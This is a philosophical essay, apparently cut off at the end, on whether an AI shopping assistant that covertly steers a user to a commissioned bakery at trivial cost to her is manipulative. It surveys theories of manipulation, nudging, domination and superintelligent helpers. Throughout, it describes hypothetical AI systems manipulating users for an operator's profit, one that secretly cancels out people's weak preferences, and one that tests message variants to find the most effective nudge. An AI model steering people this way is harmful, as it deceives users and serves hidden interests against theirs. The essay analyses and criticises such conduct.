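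On this account, the operator manipulated Dana, because it chose the order based on what it would earn, and coming first on a list is no reason to prefer a bakery. It would also have manipulated her if it had secretly put A first for her own good. The case is less clear if nobody knew what the software was doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that we could call an algorithm manipulative if its designers didn't take enough care to keep it from influencing people manipulatively.

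### A test for AI output

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, proposes that a statement by an AI system is manipulative if it leads people away from the choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, in which they have all the relevant information and enough time to think. It is deceptive if it leads them away from the beliefs they would endorse under those conditions. Neither definition depends on intentions.

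Tarsney wants stricter standards for AI than for people, partly because of cases like Dana's. People tolerate mild deception from one another, such as a car advertisement that mentions one safety award and leaves out a rival's more credible one. We expect this and allow for it, and people's roughly equal abilities limit the damage. AI systems may differ from people in scale, skill and how much we trust them. Tarsney says he trusts navigation apps so blindly that one could easily send him past particular restaurants or billboards.

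The conditions are only semi-ideal so that researchers could put people in them, or in something close to them, and see what they choose. Nobody has to decide what would be good for Dana or what a perfectly rational person would want. A standard based on what people ought to believe could let a system hide a vaccine's side effects from people who would overreact to them, but this test rules out that paternalistic excuse. The test also depends on what the informed Dana would endorse for the actual Dana, which can differ from what she would do herself. The informed Dana already knows everything relevant, so she has no reason to look for more information, but she may want her less informed self to do so.

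Dana would endorse going to A if she knew what each visit was worth to her and had time to think. The assistant leads her away from A, so by this standard the steer is manipulative, even though the visits differ in value by only ten cents. Tarsney is writing about statements, though, and the order of a list barely counts as one. If Dana were exactly indifferent, there would be no endorsed choice to lead her away from. If the assistant secretly put A first, that wouldn't count as manipulation either, because the standard depends only on what people end up choosing. Someone who objects to the secrecy will think the standard leaves out a large part of the problem.

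Weak preferences also make the test hard to carry out. Suppose Dana, informed and unhurried, would endorse A 55% of the time. To distinguish this from an even split, researchers would need nearly 800 trials at the usual standards of a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With one errand a week, that would take fifteen years. They could combine the results of many customers, but then they would learn about the average customer instead of Dana.

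Asking the assistant wouldn't help Dana much either. Tarsney discusses a proposal by Evans and colleagues that users should question AI systems about the systems' own statements, for example by asking whether a day of independent research would significantly change the user's mind. The assistant could honestly tell Dana no, because ten cents isn't significant.

The table gives each account's verdict on three versions of the steer.

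| Account | The operator puts B first to earn the euro | The software finds this order and nobody knows | The operator secretly puts A first for Dana's good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing or damaging reason | Doubtful, since she was barely deliberating | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Trickery | Yes, if it wants the order to sway her | No, since nobody tries to lead her astray | Probably not, since it moves her toward what it thinks is best |
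| Pressure | No | No | No |
| Hidden influence | Yes | No, since nobody intends to hide anything | Yes |
| Carelessness about reasons | Yes | Only if careless design is enough | Yes |
| Semi-ideal conditions | Yes | Yes | No |

Almost none of these verdicts depends on how much Dana loses. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen comes closest to letting the stakes matter. He thinks manipulation has no strict definition, and that influence is more or less manipulative depending on how many typical features it has and how strongly it has them. One such feature is an unwanted effect on the target, so a loss of only three cents makes Dana's case less typical. But the steering would still be hidden and would still exploit a weakness. If low stakes excuse the operator, they will usually do so by making the manipulation less wrong, or not wrong at all.

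### Which wrongs shrink with the stakes?

If manipulation is wrong because it harms people, it is less wrong when it harms them less. Sunstein's welfarist objection is of this kind. People usually know more than anyone else about their own tastes and circumstances, so a manipulator who takes over their decisions tends to make them worse off, especially if he is acting in his own interest.

For a single errand, this objection concerns €0.03. A three-cent rebate to Dana would remove it and still leave the operator €0.27 ahead. The objection is also weaker than usual because Dana has never compared the two bakeries, so an assistant that predicts her well might be more accurate than she is about her own tastes, though the operator would still have a conflict of interest.

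A welfarist still has reason to doubt that the average loss is only three cents. The assistant knows only that these customers split their visits evenly, and some of them might have a great deal to lose. Suppose that one in a hundred would be €10 worse off at B, perhaps because of a mild allergy they haven't yet traced to its bread. The steer adds 0.3 visits to B per errand, so these customers raise the average loss by 0.01 × 0.3 × €10 = €0.03, which roughly doubles it. The principle is unchanged, but "the stakes are low" is a prediction, and the operator gains from making it.

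The autonomy objection is that manipulation interferes with a person's control over her own decisions, regardless of how much she loses by it. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) uses the term "process harm" for harm done by the way someone is influenced. It claims that deception and lack of transparency always involve a lot of process harm, because they bypass people's rational decision-making. If so, the harm to Dana was large after all. But "always" seems too strong for a list of bakeries, where there was hardly any decision-making to bypass.

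The philosopher Sarah Buss doubts that autonomy explains much of what is wrong with manipulation. A manipulator usually leaves his target to make her own choice, and relies on her making it. Buss also argues that an autonomous person wouldn't reject all manipulation, since courtship, for example, involves a good deal of it. Defenders of the autonomy objection can answer that false information makes someone less able to get what she has decided to pursue, even if the choice is still hers. This answer is weaker in Dana's case, because she hadn't decided to pursue either bakery. She had decided to let an assistant help with her errands, and the false belief that matters is about the assistant.

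Autonomy can also matter more in some decisions than in others, regardless of price. Susser and colleagues suggest that we might tolerate some interference in what people buy but want less of it in politics, where autonomy plays a more fundamental role. If Dana is choosing between two similar loaves, very little is at stake for her. If she is torn between an old friend's bakery and one that hires former prisoners, her choice may reflect what kind of person she wants to be, even though she might not pay more for either. A system that measured stakes only by what people would pay would treat these two choices alike.

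Disrespect is the wrong that depends least on the stakes. Claudia Mills wrote that a manipulator is interested in reasons only as "causal levers", and Renzo argues that manipulators use other people's ability to act for reasons to serve the manipulators' ends. The operator found out when Dana stops paying attention and used this to earn a euro, which would be no more respectful if Dana had lost less. Marcia Baron treats manipulativeness as a vice, an excessive readiness to steer other people, and on her view a small stake may even make the manipulation worse. We might think less of someone who rigs a friend's errand for thirty cents than of someone who does it for a fortune.

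But a charge of disrespect has to be against someone. If the software found the order by itself, the order didn't reflect any attitude toward Dana. Her complaint would then be against the people who deployed a system that steers customers whenever that is profitable, and would concern that policy more than any one errand.

On other accounts, whether manipulation is wrong depends on what people owe each other. Patricia Greenspan suggests that it is wrong when it violates the terms of the relationship between the people involved, and Sophie Gibert argues that it is wrong only when it infringes some independent right. On either view, we again have to ask whether Dana has any claim over how the assistant influences her. If she has one, the operator can infringe it without harming her; otherwise, even harmful steering would be wrong only because of the harm.

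### Nudges that nobody resists

Defenders of nudges often say that nudges are open and easy to resist. Susser and colleagues largely agree about the nudges Sunstein and Thaler recommend, most of which they consider transparent and designed to correct people's weaknesses instead of exploiting them. Nutrition labels, for example, give shoppers information. Susser and colleagues are less sure about Minnesota's practice of telling taxpayers that 90% of the state's residents pay their taxes. The statement was true, but its purpose may have been hidden.

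The assistant's steer is open only in the sense that Dana can see the list, though not why B comes first. Nudges usually aim to make people better off by their own standards, and this steer does not. The remaining claim is that the steer is easy to resist. According to the philosopher Yashar Saghai, an influence is easy to resist if the person can notice it and stop herself from following it, both without much effort, so that she could easily do otherwise if she wanted to.

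The condition "if she wanted to" is decisive in Dana's case. She could go to A at any time, but an average errand is worth €9.92 to her under the steer, so always going to A would gain her only eight cents a trip. If she values her time at €12 an hour, eight cents is worth 24 seconds. For a single errand, resisting the steer is worthwhile only if she can spot it and work out which bakery she prefers in less time than that.

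One could reply that this is how things should be. If B were €5 worse, Dana would notice and go to A, so her ability to resist would protect her when she needed it. For someone who knows both bakeries, this is a good answer to worries about harm, because it limits her loss on each errand to roughly the effort it would take to be attentive. It doesn't help the Dana who has just moved to the neighbourhood, since she doesn't know that there is anything to resist.

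It is a much weaker answer to the autonomy objection. When we say that people accepted a nudge because they could have refused it, we treat their inaction as a kind of consent. That makes some sense if refusing was worth the effort. But Dana would have gone along with a steer in either direction, for any sponsor, as long as the harm to her was smaller than the effort of a few moments' thought. Her inaction shows that she didn't mind enough to investigate, but we can't infer from it that she wouldn't have objected strongly to the commission.

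### From three cents to three euros

Critics of nudging also warn of a slippery slope. The economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman argued in 2009 that policies meant to help people choose better, with little or no loss of freedom, are especially likely to expand, partly because mild and heavy-handed policies differ only in degree. A default that people can leave with one click differs little from one that takes two clicks, and two clicks differ little from a short form, so each step looks reasonable beside the last. Rizzo and Whitman thought the risk was even greater if policymakers share the biases they are trying to correct.

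If a loss of €0.03 per errand is too small to matter, then raising Dana's loss by another €0.03 can't turn an acceptable steer into an unacceptable one. After 99 such additions she is losing €3.00 per errand. This is the puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap of sand into something else. The reasoning must go wrong somewhere, so it doesn't prove that the first three cents were unacceptable. The more practical worry is that the operator may keep increasing the loss, because it earns more with each step and nine cents won't seem like much to staff who are used to six.

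Sunstein and Thaler reply that requiring easy ways to opt out makes the slippery slope less steep. More generally, limiting what can justify steering can stop the slide. Suppose an operator may steer people only toward what they would choose on reflection, only if they can turn the steering off with one click, and only if the operator would be willing to explain publicly what it is doing. Each new use of steering must then meet these conditions itself, and can't be justified by its resemblance to an earlier one. To go further, the operator would have to break a rule it had stated.

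This reply works best when the limits are based on the kind of reason for steering. The commission fails the requirement to serve people's own preferences on the first errand, when it costs Dana three cents, so there is no accepted small case from which to move gradually to larger ones. The reply works badly for an operator whose only justification is that the loss is small, because no clear point separates small losses from large ones. The operator could adopt a cap, such as five cents per errand. Any such number would be somewhat arbitrary, but so are speed limits, and they are still useful. However, a cap on each errand would not stop losses from adding up over many errands.

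### Three positions on three cents

Philosophers disagree about how strong the case against manipulation is, and their disagreement suggests three views of Dana's errand. Some think manipulation is only presumed wrong, and that circumstances can cancel the presumption completely, as they do for a feint in football. Others think manipulation always counts against an action, but other considerations can outweigh it. Their usual example is an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb.

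The most permissive position is that a trivial steer is not wrong, because low stakes cancel the presumption. A stricter position is that the operator did Dana a small wrong, which modest benefits can outweigh. The strictest is that the operator wronged her fully but owes her very little, because she lost very little. Common-law courts treat trespass in roughly this way. A landowner can win a case against someone who crossed his land without damaging anything, even if the court awards only a token sum.

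Suppose the operator could label B's place on the list as paid for, which would cut B's share of Dana's visits from 80% to 60%. The label would cost the operator 0.2 × €1 = €0.20 per errand. If the steer is no wrong, the operator has no moral reason to add the label, even if it were free. If it is a small wrong, the operator should add a free label, but losing €0.20 might excuse leaving it off. If it is a full wrong, the operator has to add the label or stop steering, whatever that costs, because it was never entitled to the extra money.

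The permissive position is plausible if Dana wouldn't mind after learning everything, including the commission. It is less plausible as a general rule for people who seem not to care, because the operator can't tell which of them would mind.

Treating the steering as a small wrong makes good sense when somebody else benefits. A city that sends a few people to B to shorten Saturday's queue at A could fairly say that the time saved outweighs what it does to Dana. It is harder to see how the operator's own profit could outweigh it. In the interrogator's case, other people's lives outweigh the manipulation. If a manipulator's earnings could also count, a small wrong would become easier to justify as he made more money from it.

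The main objection to calling it a full wrong is that this seems absurdly severe, since shops arrange their shelves for profit and hardly anyone thinks that they wrong each customer by doing so. But customers know that a shop is trying to sell them things, whereas Dana believes that the assistant is helping her run her own errands. If she paid a person to do that, and he secretly took a euro from bakery B for each visit he arranged, she would have a serious complaint even if the bread were just as good. The sum at issue needn't be three cents, either, because in common-law countries an agent who takes a secret commission generally has to hand it over to the person he works for, even if that person lost nothing.

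## Does it matter that the steerer is far more capable than the person?

A human helper who secretly took commissions from bakery B would still leave most of Dana's week alone, because he couldn't reliably predict where she was about to go or what would change her mind. A much more capable assistant would rarely be wrong about either. If it always knew both, it would no longer be obvious in what sense she was choosing a bakery.

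### A gift of $250

Yudkowsky's *Free to Optimize* (2009) describes people as steering their own futures toward what they prefer, and a helper as someone who pushes in roughly the same direction. Human helpers can't push very precisely, so the person always has something left to steer. A far more intelligent helper might leave the person nothing to steer, and so cut the link between what they choose and how their life goes. People who counted on its help might also stop using their own strength, as some heirs to large fortunes do.

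To illustrate the lost link, he imagines a very powerful AI that predicts you will earn $999,750 if it leaves you alone. Its goal is for you to have at least $1,000,000, so it gives you $250, and you earn the rest as predicted. How much of this outcome was your own doing?

One way to answer is to count dollars. You earned 99.975% of the money and the AI gave you 0.025%. The other way is to consider what would have happened if you had done nothing. The AI would have foreseen that too, and would have given you the whole $1,000,000. You end up with $1,000,000 or *w*, the amount you would earn by yourself, whichever is larger. As long as *w* is less than $1,000,000, working harder reduces the AI's gift but doesn't change your total.

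The two answers differ over counterfactual dependence, or whether the outcome would have been different if you had acted differently. Someone who counts dollars can say that it obviously would have been, because the AI has handed over $250 and left, so if you stop working now, $250 is all you will have. The reply is that the gift should not be treated as fixed, because the AI chose its size by accurately forecasting your decision.

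Yudkowsky connects this to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. You can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box containing $1,000. An excellent predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. People who take just the closed box reason as if the predictor's earlier act depended on what they decide now. Anyone who reasons that way should also say that if they had decided to be idle, the gift would have been $1,000,000.

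Now suppose the AI gives you $1,000,000 whatever you do, and you earn $999,750 on top, for a total of $1,999,750. This gift is 4,000 times as large, but Yudkowsky's defender of the what-if answer thinks it interferes less, because your total is now *w* + $1,000,000 and still rises by a dollar for every dollar you earn. The defender would object again if the AI gave you the same $1,000,000 because it wanted you to have exactly $1,999,750, since the AI would then have made up for any change in your effort.

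This seems to make the value of a gift depend on the giver's reasoning, even when the gift and the result are the same. Yudkowsky accepts this. Someone trying to cure cancer needn't care how the cure comes about, but people can care how their own lives come about, and an AI that wants to help them has to respect that.

One reader suggested in the comments that he didn't need to go so far. It is enough to ask what the AI would have done if you had worked more or less, and whether the difference in the outcome would have matched the difference in your effort. This is an improvement because it treats two AIs alike if they would have acted alike in every case, even if they reason differently. It also gives the right result for the exact-target AI, which would have paid you more if you had earned less.

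Other readers sided with the dollar count. One said the future still depends strongly on what you do, because you either work and earn a fortune or receive one and live in idleness. It would be odd for someone who didn't care which of these happened to care how the AI arrived at $250. Another thought we should measure the AI's help against what you would have had without it, which is $999,750. That is a sensible way to measure how much the AI gave you, but not how much of the result was still up to you.

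### Rules instead of interventions

Yudkowsky takes his remedy from law. Judges follow precedent even when they could improve on it, because people can plan only if they know how courts will rule. He suggests that a superintelligence could similarly improve the rules by which the world works, keep those rules stable and easy to understand, and otherwise not meddle. People could then work within the rules as they do with gravity, which they learn about in order to build aeroplanes instead of praying for exceptions. He proposed this as a minimum that any other solution should at least match.

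The flat $1,000,000 is a rule of this kind. A commenter compared it to welfare payments and said he would much rather have a fixed weekly sum than an official who decides how much money would be good for him.

Some readers doubted that the rules could stay simple. They argued that the improvements people want tend to involve complicated criteria, so applying them might take intelligence, and people would then live in a world run by an alien mind. The answer in the comments was that people need to understand the rules but not the process that produced them. Yudkowsky added that judges' reasoning is complicated too, but other people can predict it because they reason in much the same way. He admitted that modern law fails his test, since nobody can know all of it. Another reader complained that a predictable system keeps repeating its mistakes.

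For Dana's assistant, such a rule might be to list the nearest bakery first for every customer. She could learn the rule and allow for it. The assistant would be less helpful to people with unusual tastes, but they don't lose much when little is at stake. But "whichever bakery pays us comes first" is just as stable and easy to understand. Yudkowsky asked for better rules as well as predictable ones, and we can't judge which rules are better by predictability alone.

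### Losing control of something one hardly values

The assistant in the original example is crude. It always lists B first, and Dana still goes to A one time in five. A more capable assistant could predict each afternoon whether she is heading to A or B. It would intervene only when she is heading to A, and would do the least needed to redirect her, such as mentioning a rye loaf or waiting ten minutes before reminding her. She would then go to B every time. This would cost her 0.5 × €0.10 = €0.05 per errand on average and earn the operator an extra €0.50.

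On half of these days the assistant left her alone, so someone who looked only at its actions would say she chose B freely. But if she had been inclined to go to A, she would have ended up at B anyway, because the assistant, like the AI with the $250, cancels out whatever she contributes. With the crude version, Dana would go to A more often if she came to like it a little more, whereas the better assistant would just push slightly harder. This works only while her preference is weak, so a capable system can take the most complete control over the choices people care least about. No remark about rye bread would get Dana to pass up something she really wanted.

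*Free to Optimize* gives Dana little reason to object when the assistant steers her to one bakery over another. Yudkowsky describes steering one's own future as moving it toward what one prefers. If Dana has no preference between the bakeries, she wasn't steering in that sense, and the assistant takes nothing from her. If her preference is worth ten cents to her, it takes very little. She can still object that she doesn't want anyone else optimizing her life, but only if she minds.

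She could object to being steered even if she never noticed it. In the comments, the philosopher Toby Ord asked whether two people in the same brain state could have different amounts of "fun", Yudkowsky's word in these essays for what makes a life good. Yudkowsky said yes, because it matters whether the person someone loves is real or a puppet without feelings. By the same reasoning, a wish to run one's own errands is about what actually happens, so the feeling of running them doesn't satisfy it.

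Another commenter suggested that people resist being optimized because most agents who could optimize our ancestors were selfish, and anyone who didn't resist ended up working for them. If so, resistance is appropriate toward an operator who earns a euro each time. It may be misplaced toward an AI that is trying to help, though people could reasonably keep resisting if they can't tell which one they are dealing with.

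The discussion *Is “Control” of a Superintelligence Possible?* (2022) includes an extreme example. Suppose sipping your water at 10:04:22 would be 0.000000001% better for you than sipping it three seconds later. A superintelligence that cared about every such difference would arrange for you to sip it then, and it would treat everything else in your life the same way. The commenter who gave this example thought that people would then have lost all control, even if the system wanted only what was good for them. He asked how much "slack" a superintelligence would have, meaning how many outcomes it would leave to people because it had no preference about them.

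A human helper leaves people some room to choose because he doesn't know enough to steer them precisely. If an AI system does know enough, someone has to deliberately design it to leave that room. Choices like Dana's are an easy place to start, because almost nothing is lost by leaving them to her.

### Power that nobody uses

Another case from the comments on *Free to Optimize* involves no interference. Someone is about to cast a tie-breaking vote. A second person, who wants a particular result, secretly aims a machine at the voter's head and sets it to fire if the vote goes the other way. The voter votes as the second person hoped, so the machine does nothing, and the voter never learns about it. Almost everyone would say the second person did something wrong.

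The republican tradition in political philosophy, named after ancient Rome, explains cases like this through the idea of domination. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, says that one agent interferes with another's choice by removing an option, replacing it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do one of these things. Misrepresentation includes manipulating how a person perceives an option. An agent dominates someone if it has the power to interfere more or less at will, whether or not it ever does. The Romans' standard example was the slave, who might do as he liked all day under an indulgent master, but only because the master let him. Pettit's modern example is an employee who speaks freely at election time because her employer, who could fire her for it, chooses not to.

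On this view, freedom requires that nobody else has such unchecked power, however kind they are. *Digital Domination* (2025) applies the idea to AI using Pettit's 1996 definition, under which the dominating party can interfere "with impunity and at will" in certain of the other's choices. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) says that one agent dominates another if it has enough power over the other's information or circumstances that the other chooses whatever it wants, whether or not that fits the other's values. This definition describes the better version of Dana's assistant almost exactly.

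In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that superior ability makes this problem worse. The usual republican remedy is to let people challenge and overrule those in power. That works only if people can tell when someone is misusing power. If a superintelligence governed them, even a perfectly benevolent one, they often couldn't tell. Rost considers six conditions a governing institution should meet. He thinks better institutional design could fix some of the failures he finds, but not this one, which he says calls for new political theory. He also notes that checks which normally work independently would start to fail together, since they all rely on the same ability to oversee the system.

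Dana is better off than Rost's citizens because she can delete the assistant, and a rival company's equally capable AI could examine its lists for her. Someone with the power to stop the assistant must be able to understand what it is doing, but that person doesn't have to be Dana.

Pettit's account of domination is lenient about trifles in three ways, so the power to choose Dana's bakery may not be serious enough to count. First, he treats two variants as the same option if no difference between them matters to the person or is conventionally thought to matter, as with sending an opinion to a newspaper by letter or by email. If Dana is exactly indifferent, A and B may just be two ways of buying bread. Second, he thinks domination is clearly objectionable only when it affects the basic liberties, the choices that are important for flourishing in a given society. Third, he asks only for enough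 security that people can look one another in the eye without reason for fear or deference, which may not require any protection against trivial penalties.

So an assistant that could influence only Dana's choice of bakery wouldn't dominate her. But an assistant that can influence that choice can probably also influence which doctor she sees and which jobs she applies for. Even if it left those choices alone for years, on Pettit's view she would still be dominated, provided the operator knows it has the power. (He holds that someone who doesn't know they could interfere isn't strictly able to.) The three cents then matter mainly as evidence of what the operator can do.

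Niko Kolodny, the philosopher Pettit is answering, thinks the deeper complaint is about being placed below another person in a hierarchy. As Pettit presents this view, it applies only between natural persons who have a real relationship, and only if they are aware of the difference in power. A customer steered by software without suspecting it would therefore have no complaint of this kind, which is strange because the steering works best when she suspects nothing.

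### A liberal reply

Many liberals think that only interference takes away freedom. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer defend a version of this view that can explain what is wrong with unchecked power. According to *Liberal vs. Republican Notions of Freedom*, they hold that how free a person is now depends partly on how likely others are to interfere with her later. People under someone's unchecked power are usually less free because they usually face a higher risk of interference, but they lose very little freedom if that risk is tiny.

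This would avoid an awkward consequence of the republican view. Almost everyone could interfere with us if they chose to, and the philosopher Gerald Gaus objected that republicans treat constraints we barely feel as making us unfree.

Goldwater explains in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy* that Carter and Kramer accept that a slave's unfreedom then depends on how likely interference is, which is a contingent fact. Pettit objects, partly because people could make themselves free by flattery. *Freedom*, an essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, retells an example he takes from Mary Wollstonecraft. If only interference counts, a wife whose husband has legal power over her is free if she pleases him so well that he is never inclined to interfere.

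Dana could do something similar without trying. If she happened to go to B every week, the assistant would have no reason to redirect her, and the chance of interference would be close to zero. It would be strange to say that she gained her freedom by doing what the operator wanted. Carter and Kramer can answer that she still isn't free to go to A undisturbed, because the assistant would probably interfere if she tried. This is a good answer, and it makes the liberal view depend on what a steerer would do in other circumstances, much as the commenter on the $250 case proposed.

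The two sides still disagree about a system that would never misuse its power under any circumstances. Liberals can say that its users lose no freedom, while Pettit would say that they still depend on its goodwill. The disagreement matters little in practice for an actual assistant, because the operator can retrain it next month and Dana can't estimate the risk. Both sides would want some check on the operator.

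### No neutral wording

Some bakery has to come first on Dana's list, and a capable assistant can predict which one she will visit for each way of ordering the list. Saying nothing would also affect her choice predictably, and it would leave her without the help she asked for.

A less capable assistant influences the person in the same ways without foreseeing the effects. If foreseeing an effect were enough to make influence wrong, an assistant's influence could become wrong merely because it learned more about the person, even if it kept saying exactly the same things. People who know each other well can often foresee how they will influence each other. A woman may know that her brother will go and see a film if she mentions it, and it is still fine for her to mention it.

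A more promising distinction is between effects the assistant foresees and effects it aims at. A commenter in the discussion of superintelligence and control pointed out that a system that can predict exactly what a person will decide doesn't have to act to bring about the decision it prefers. We can tell the two apart by asking what the assistant would do if the forecast were reversed. Suppose it lists bakeries alphabetically, knowing that this sends most people to A. If it learned that people had started to favour the last item on a list, it would still list the bakeries alphabetically, so it wasn't aiming at A. The operator's assistant, which aims at B, would move B to the bottom.

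The distinction doesn't excuse every outcome that a system foresees but doesn't aim for. If the assistant knows that Dana is allergic to something in A's bread, it shouldn't send her there just because A comes first in the alphabet. Someone could also pick the alphabetical rule because it favours a particular bakery, and then that person is aiming for the outcome. A reasonable standard would let the assistant's forecast affect its wording only for the sake of Dana's own interests and wishes. If she has no preference and nothing else of hers is at stake, the forecast should make no difference to what the assistant says.

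The same commenters raised the possibility that an AI might deliberately limit how well it predicts people, out of respect for those who dislike feeling that their choices are predetermined. This would leave people the room that human helpers leave them by predicting imperfectly, but it would also make the assistant worse at noticing problems such as allergies.

### Does the line survive good prediction?

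Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that we can rely much on the distinction between good and bad influence. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), he asks how to build an AI that counsels people without manipulating them when what they want is unsettled and easy to change. He argues that the distinction rests on a mistaken picture of free will.

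People intuitively treat a person's will as a source of action that has no causes of its own. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we trace the press back to Bob's will and say that Bob manipulated him. If we trace it back to Ahmed's own will, we look no further. But Ahmed's will has causes too, and Byrnes thinks that learning about them makes his action seem less his own. Even a hormone from an empty stomach can feel a little like a puppeteer. The better a system can model someone, the more of these causes it can identify, and the less sense it makes for the system to ask whether an action came from the person's will or from something else. A system that predicted people perfectly might see them the way we see a pile of rocks to be balanced, and so have no concern for letting them make up their own minds.

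Byrnes also thinks that whether people call an influence "manipulation" depends on whether they like it. Those who are good at changing others' minds usually call what they do counsel or inspiration. He fears that an AI with its own goals would do the same, gradually shifting people's wishes while describing this as helpful advice, so that a desire not to manipulate would hardly restrain it.

Byrnes reviews several candidates for a definition that would hold up better. In 2024, Max Harms proposed, as a stopgap, penalising any difference between what a person values and what she would have valued if the AI had done nothing. Byrnes objected that this would also penalise good advice, since true facts can change what people want. Harms replied that the proposal concerns what people ultimately value, not their plans. The AI could tell someone that a shop is closed, but it shouldn't change how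 much she cares about pigs by telling her harrowing stories about them. Byrnes conceded that he might have overstated the problem. Another possible baseline is what a person would conclude after unlimited reflection in good conditions. Byrnes considers this worth exploring, but he isn't sure that such reflection has a definite result, and he has no idea how to train the kind of AI he studies to aim at it.

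Jacob Cannell proposed in 2022 that AI should aim at empowering people. Byrnes took him to mean that an AI would learn from its own case how to avoid being manipulated, and could then apply this to people. He doubted that this would work, because an AI that wants paperclips has a simple reason to protect that goal, whereas people are still working out what they want. Cannell replied that Byrnes hadn't quite described his view, and that an AI which sought only its own empowerment would be dangerous. He added that even an AI maximising people's empowerment might find that the best way to do so was to manipulate them. Abram Demski's "Vingean agency" identifies an agent as something whose results we can predict better than its actions. People count as agents by this test, but so would a person who pursued paperclips ingeniously because an AI had brainwashed them into loving paperclips.

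The candidate Byrnes finds closest to our intuitions is that the AI should inform people without aiming at what they end up wanting. He rejects it because he wants AI to explain difficult truths, especially about how to make AI safe. To do that well, the AI has to care whether people understand, like an argumentative expert who keeps looking for a clearer way to put things. But what people believe affects what they want. One commenter replied that the AI could aim for people to fully understand the evidence while staying indifferent to what they conclude.

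His objection has little force for choices like Dana's, because the assistant can tell her any difficult truth about bakeries without caring which one she visits. The distinction between aiming and foreseeing also doesn't obviously weaken as prediction improves, because it concerns how the assistant picks its words, and that stays the same however many causes we find behind her behaviour. Byrnes may be right that the idea of an uncaused will is confused, but we can still ask whether the assistant would have changed the list if the forecast had been reversed. Whether developers can train a system to have no such aim is a separate, technical question.

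### Wentworth's reply and some others

John Wentworth, another safety researcher, replied that non-manipulation probably does have an exact definition, though nobody has found it. He expects general intelligence to work by splitting problems into smaller ones and handing these to parts of itself. A part working on one small problem could often do better by taking over the others and making them work on it too. A mind whose parts kept doing this would be useless for anything complicated. Any powerful intelligence must therefore have some way for its parts to use one another without hijacking one another, and Wentworth guesses that different minds would arrive at similar solutions. He admits that we can't learn from this argument what the solution is.

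Byrnes doubted that minds have such separate parts. He gave the example of someone hurrying to dry a wool sweater before going out, who doesn't ruin it in a hot dryer because she never quite forgets that she wants to look nice. Wentworth answered that people do get absorbed in a small task and forget what it was for. Byrnes agreed, but thought they later notice the failure and learn from it.

Even if Wentworth is right about minds, the definition might not transfer to Dana. The parts of a mind serve one overall purpose, so a part that works against that purpose has gone wrong. Dana and the operator don't share a purpose on this errand, and when she hardly cares where she goes, her own aims give us little to judge the influence by.

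Other replies were less ambitious. Some commenters thought that people could judge the cases themselves, since many are clear and someone can consent to being influenced, as therapy clients do. Someone answered that a fair number of clients later feel that their therapist or coach manipulated them. Another commenter preferred to ask whether a change of mind is "legitimate", meaning roughly that the person would trust the opinions it leads to. For example, many people don't want to try heroin, although they know that they would then want more, because they don't regard that as a legitimate way to change their minds.

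A commenter proposed the test that best fits weak preferences, which is whether the outcome depends on the person. If an AI is set on promoting pink ponies, we can predict that its conversations will end in favour of them without knowing anything about the person. If it is giving counsel, we would need to know what the person is like to predict the outcome. The better assistant does worse on this test than the crude one, even though it adjusts its push to each customer instead of giving them all the same one. With it, everyone with a weak preference ends up at B, whatever that preference is.

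The test needs care, because good advice can also lead everyone to the same place. If A has closed for the week, an honest assistant will send all its customers to B, so we would have to check whether the customers share a reason to go there. The test also can't detect much when customers really are indifferent, because they have no differing preferences for the outcome to reflect. In that case, we could vary the commission instead of the customer, and see whether people start going to A when A pays it.

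## How easily are people steered on matters they care little about?

Varying the commission would show whether Dana's visits change with it, but not how large an effect to expect. In the example, a reordered list and a late-afternoon reminder increase how often she visits B from half the time to 80% of the time. Those figures are invented, but several hundred experiments on nudges and a few recent ones on AI assistants give some idea of whether they are realistic.

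Researchers often report such effects as Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If half of a group would choose an option anyway, an effect of *d* = 0.2 raises that share to about 58%, and *d* = 0.5 raises it to about 70%. Dana's rise to 80% corresponds to a *d* of about 0.8.

### The average nudge

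*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens et al., 2022) combined 447 results from 212 publications and found an average effect of *d* = 0.43. If half of people would choose an option without a nudge, an effect of that size would raise the share to about two-thirds. The paper also found moderate publication bias. Researchers are more likely to write up studies with clear positive results, and journals are more likely to accept them, so an average of published studies is usually too high.

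Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) thought the bias was severe. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, they reanalysed the same data with a method that combines several models of how studies go missing and gives more weight to those that predict the data best. The average effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04, which would move an even split to about 52%. When they used only the most precise result from each study, it was 0.11. They found strong evidence that nudges which only provide information have no effect on average. The evidence was inconclusive for nudges that change how the choice is set up.

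Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) tried three other corrections in a letter published the same day, *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08. But they also stressed how much the effects vary. If publication bias is severe, Mertens and colleagues' estimates imply an average of 0.08, with 95% of the effects within 1.00 of that average.

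This variation is the basis of a recent defence of nudging. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), a blog post reanalysing the data, reports that 91% of the published effects are positive. The correction models assume that true effects follow a bell curve. When a model centres that curve near zero, it implies that many negative effects went unpublished. But the same data would arise if most nudges did almost nothing, a few worked well, and hardly any backfired. The models can't show which explanation is correct.

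The post estimates that, even in Maier and colleagues' model, the nudges that work in the intended direction have an average effect of 0.26. But this average counts only the positive effects, so it would be above zero even if the effects of all nudges varied around an average of zero. It doesn't show that someone who picks a nudge from the literature should expect it to work.

For someone who can test nudges before using them, however, the spread of effects matters more than the average. Suppose true effects average 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.3, roughly the post's figures from Maier and colleagues' model. The best of ten nudges drawn at random would have an effect of about 0.5. An AI system with many users can try ten versions of a message in an afternoon and keep the one that works best. So an assistant could steer people quite well even if the average nudge in the literature does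 almost nothing.

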